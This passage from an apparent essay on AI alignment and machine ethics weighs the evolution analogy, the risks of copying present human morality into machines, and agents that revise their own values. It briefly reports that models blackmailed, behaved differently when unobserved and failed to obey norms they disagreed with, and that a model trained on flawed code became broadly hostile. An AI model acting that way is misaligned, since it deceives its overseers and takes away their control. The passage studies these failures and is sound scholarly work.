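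Breeding is the better comparison for training on human preferences, because in both cases people select for what they want. But breeders select on the behaviour they see, so a dog that bites only when its owner is away will continue to be bred. The blackmail experiment illustrates this limit.

Other critics think arguing from the evolution analogy is out of date. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have betrayed them. It adds that researchers now have direct evidence of how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and argues that even poor evidence of that kind is much better than the analogy. A comment in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says that if one must have an analogy, brains are closer to deep learning than evolution is. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables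 and allegories where readers would expect evidence.

These critics are right that we should now rely mainly on experiments, but not all the results support them. The model trained on flawed code became broadly hostile, though nobody had chosen this, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Training another model on principles against deception reduced its bad conduct by a large factor, which fits Pope's view that developers can correct the problems they see.

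The dependence premise applies to training as well as to human evolution, but in training the conditions are known. Developers can record every sentence a model learns from, the order in which it learns and every reward it receives. They lack a reliable account of which conditions produce which values, but they can reduce this uncertainty by changing one condition and running the training again, which researchers can't do with human evolution.

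### Whether human morality is the right target

Even a faithful copy of human morality might not be worth having. Kenward and Sinclair argue that copying present morality could do harm by fixing it in place. People prefer machines whose moral decisions agree with their own, so companies will tend to build machines that reflect current norms. People also tend to stop questioning an automatic system that usually seems right. If they consult such machines when they might otherwise have listened to a reformer, unpopular but better ideas will spread less easily.

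A moral rule built into a widely used machine could become hard to remove, as some legal rules have. English employment law kept rules designed for masters and servants long after they stopped suiting modern employers and employees, partly because newer laws built on the old ones.

Kenward and Sinclair claim that this would impede progress, but they give only a sufficient condition for progress. A change in values counts if it alters behaviour so that catastrophic, large-scale suffering becomes much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is the environment, where they think present norms are inadequate to prevent disaster.

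Kenward and Sinclair's inference is incomplete. They say that machines reflecting the status quo will impede progress if people sometimes follow these machines when they might have followed progressive voices. But people may also follow a machine when they would otherwise have followed a demagogue. Whether the machine slows progress overall depends on how often each happens and with what effect. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that they had little direct evidence, because few machines were making moral decisions in 2021.

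Kenward and Sinclair see two difficulties with giving machines better values than most people hold. First, a small group of engineers would choose those values for everyone, without even the rough democratic legitimacy of following common opinion. Second, people might resent the machines. Psychologists have found that people often belittle those who seem morally superior and discount advice from those they regard as outsiders. A machine with advanced moral views could provoke both reactions.

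Kenward and Sinclair also expected machines to be poor at moral persuasion, since they can only offer reasons and can't set an example or make a sacrifice. That looks less convincing now. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that a conversation with a language model reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Beliefs about conspiracies aren't moral values, but the result shows that reasons from a machine can change minds. It also makes the question of legitimacy more serious, since a persuasive machine with badly chosen values would do more damage than one that people ignored.

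Pereira and colleagues also worry about fixing norms in place. They avoid statistical copies of human choices because what most people prefer may be mistaken, and copying would perpetuate the mistake. They look instead for strategies that remain stable in an evolving population. But stability is no better a test of what is right than majority preference. The population of greedy and modest bargainers described earlier was stable, and so was the norm of wearing a painful neck ring.

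In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a reason to doubt that human evolution fixed a single morality to copy. They start by noting that many evolutionary accounts suggest people evolved to care about their own group and distrust outsiders. Yet over the last few centuries, people have abolished slavery in law almost everywhere, extended rights to foreigners and begun to protect animals that can give them nothing in return. Some writers conclude that such inclusive attitudes go against human nature and can't last.

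Buchanan and Powell reply that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response, much as some plants grow one kind of leaf under water and another above it. Hostility develops readily where there are signs of disease, scarcity or violent competition between groups, and much less where people feel secure. On this view, inclusive morality needs favourable conditions and institutions that maintain them, but no change in human nature.

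If the same agents would develop an exclusive morality in a dangerous world and a more generous one in a safer world, simulating the past accurately could defeat the designer's purpose. A simulation of a dangerous Pleistocene might produce the exclusive form. The designer would have to decide which form to aim for, and archaeological evidence could not settle that choice. Training on human writing raises the same issue, because people wrote some of it when they felt secure and some when they were afraid.

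Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents to have values of their own. He says that trying to make humanity more objective by consulting more humans is like drying oneself with a wet towel. He argues that groups often reason better when their members differ in knowledge, methods and assumptions, and that advanced artificial systems would differ from people more than people differ from one another. Such systems would have no biological need for food, no desire for social status, different senses and a different kind of memory, and they could combine all of these differences in a single process of judgement.

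An unfamiliar outlook isn't necessarily useful. A system that valued only prime numbers, for example, would have little to teach anyone about fairness. Gudmunsen accepts that diversity can increase conflict within a group, and he doesn't claim that artificial systems would make better decisions than people. He says a child's odd analogy may help a group of adults even though the child would decide badly alone. That suggests using an unfamiliar moral agent as a critic, with people weighing its arguments, before giving it control over a hospital or a power grid.

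An agent with full moral capacity might also examine the values its designers gave it. *Free agents* describes a design for a system that learns to reason under uncertainty by interacting with its environment, then applies the same principles to its own values. Such an agent would become morally uncertain, so it might begin by believing that only humans matter, notice that it has no good reason to exclude animals, and change its mind.

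People can use their moral capacity to reject moral content they inherited. Sarah and Angelina Grimké, for example, grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina and became prominent abolitionists. A designer who wants a machine to be capable of this has to accept that it may reject values the designer is sure of, and that its reasons may be bad. Training the machine never to question certain norms makes it more predictable but removes part of what makes moral judgement useful in new cases. Developers can choose a position between these extremes, for instance by letting a system argue freely against a norm while requiring it to obey the norm until people agree to change it. This works only if the system reliably obeys even when it has concluded that the norm is wrong, and models failed in this kind of conflict in the blackmail experiment.
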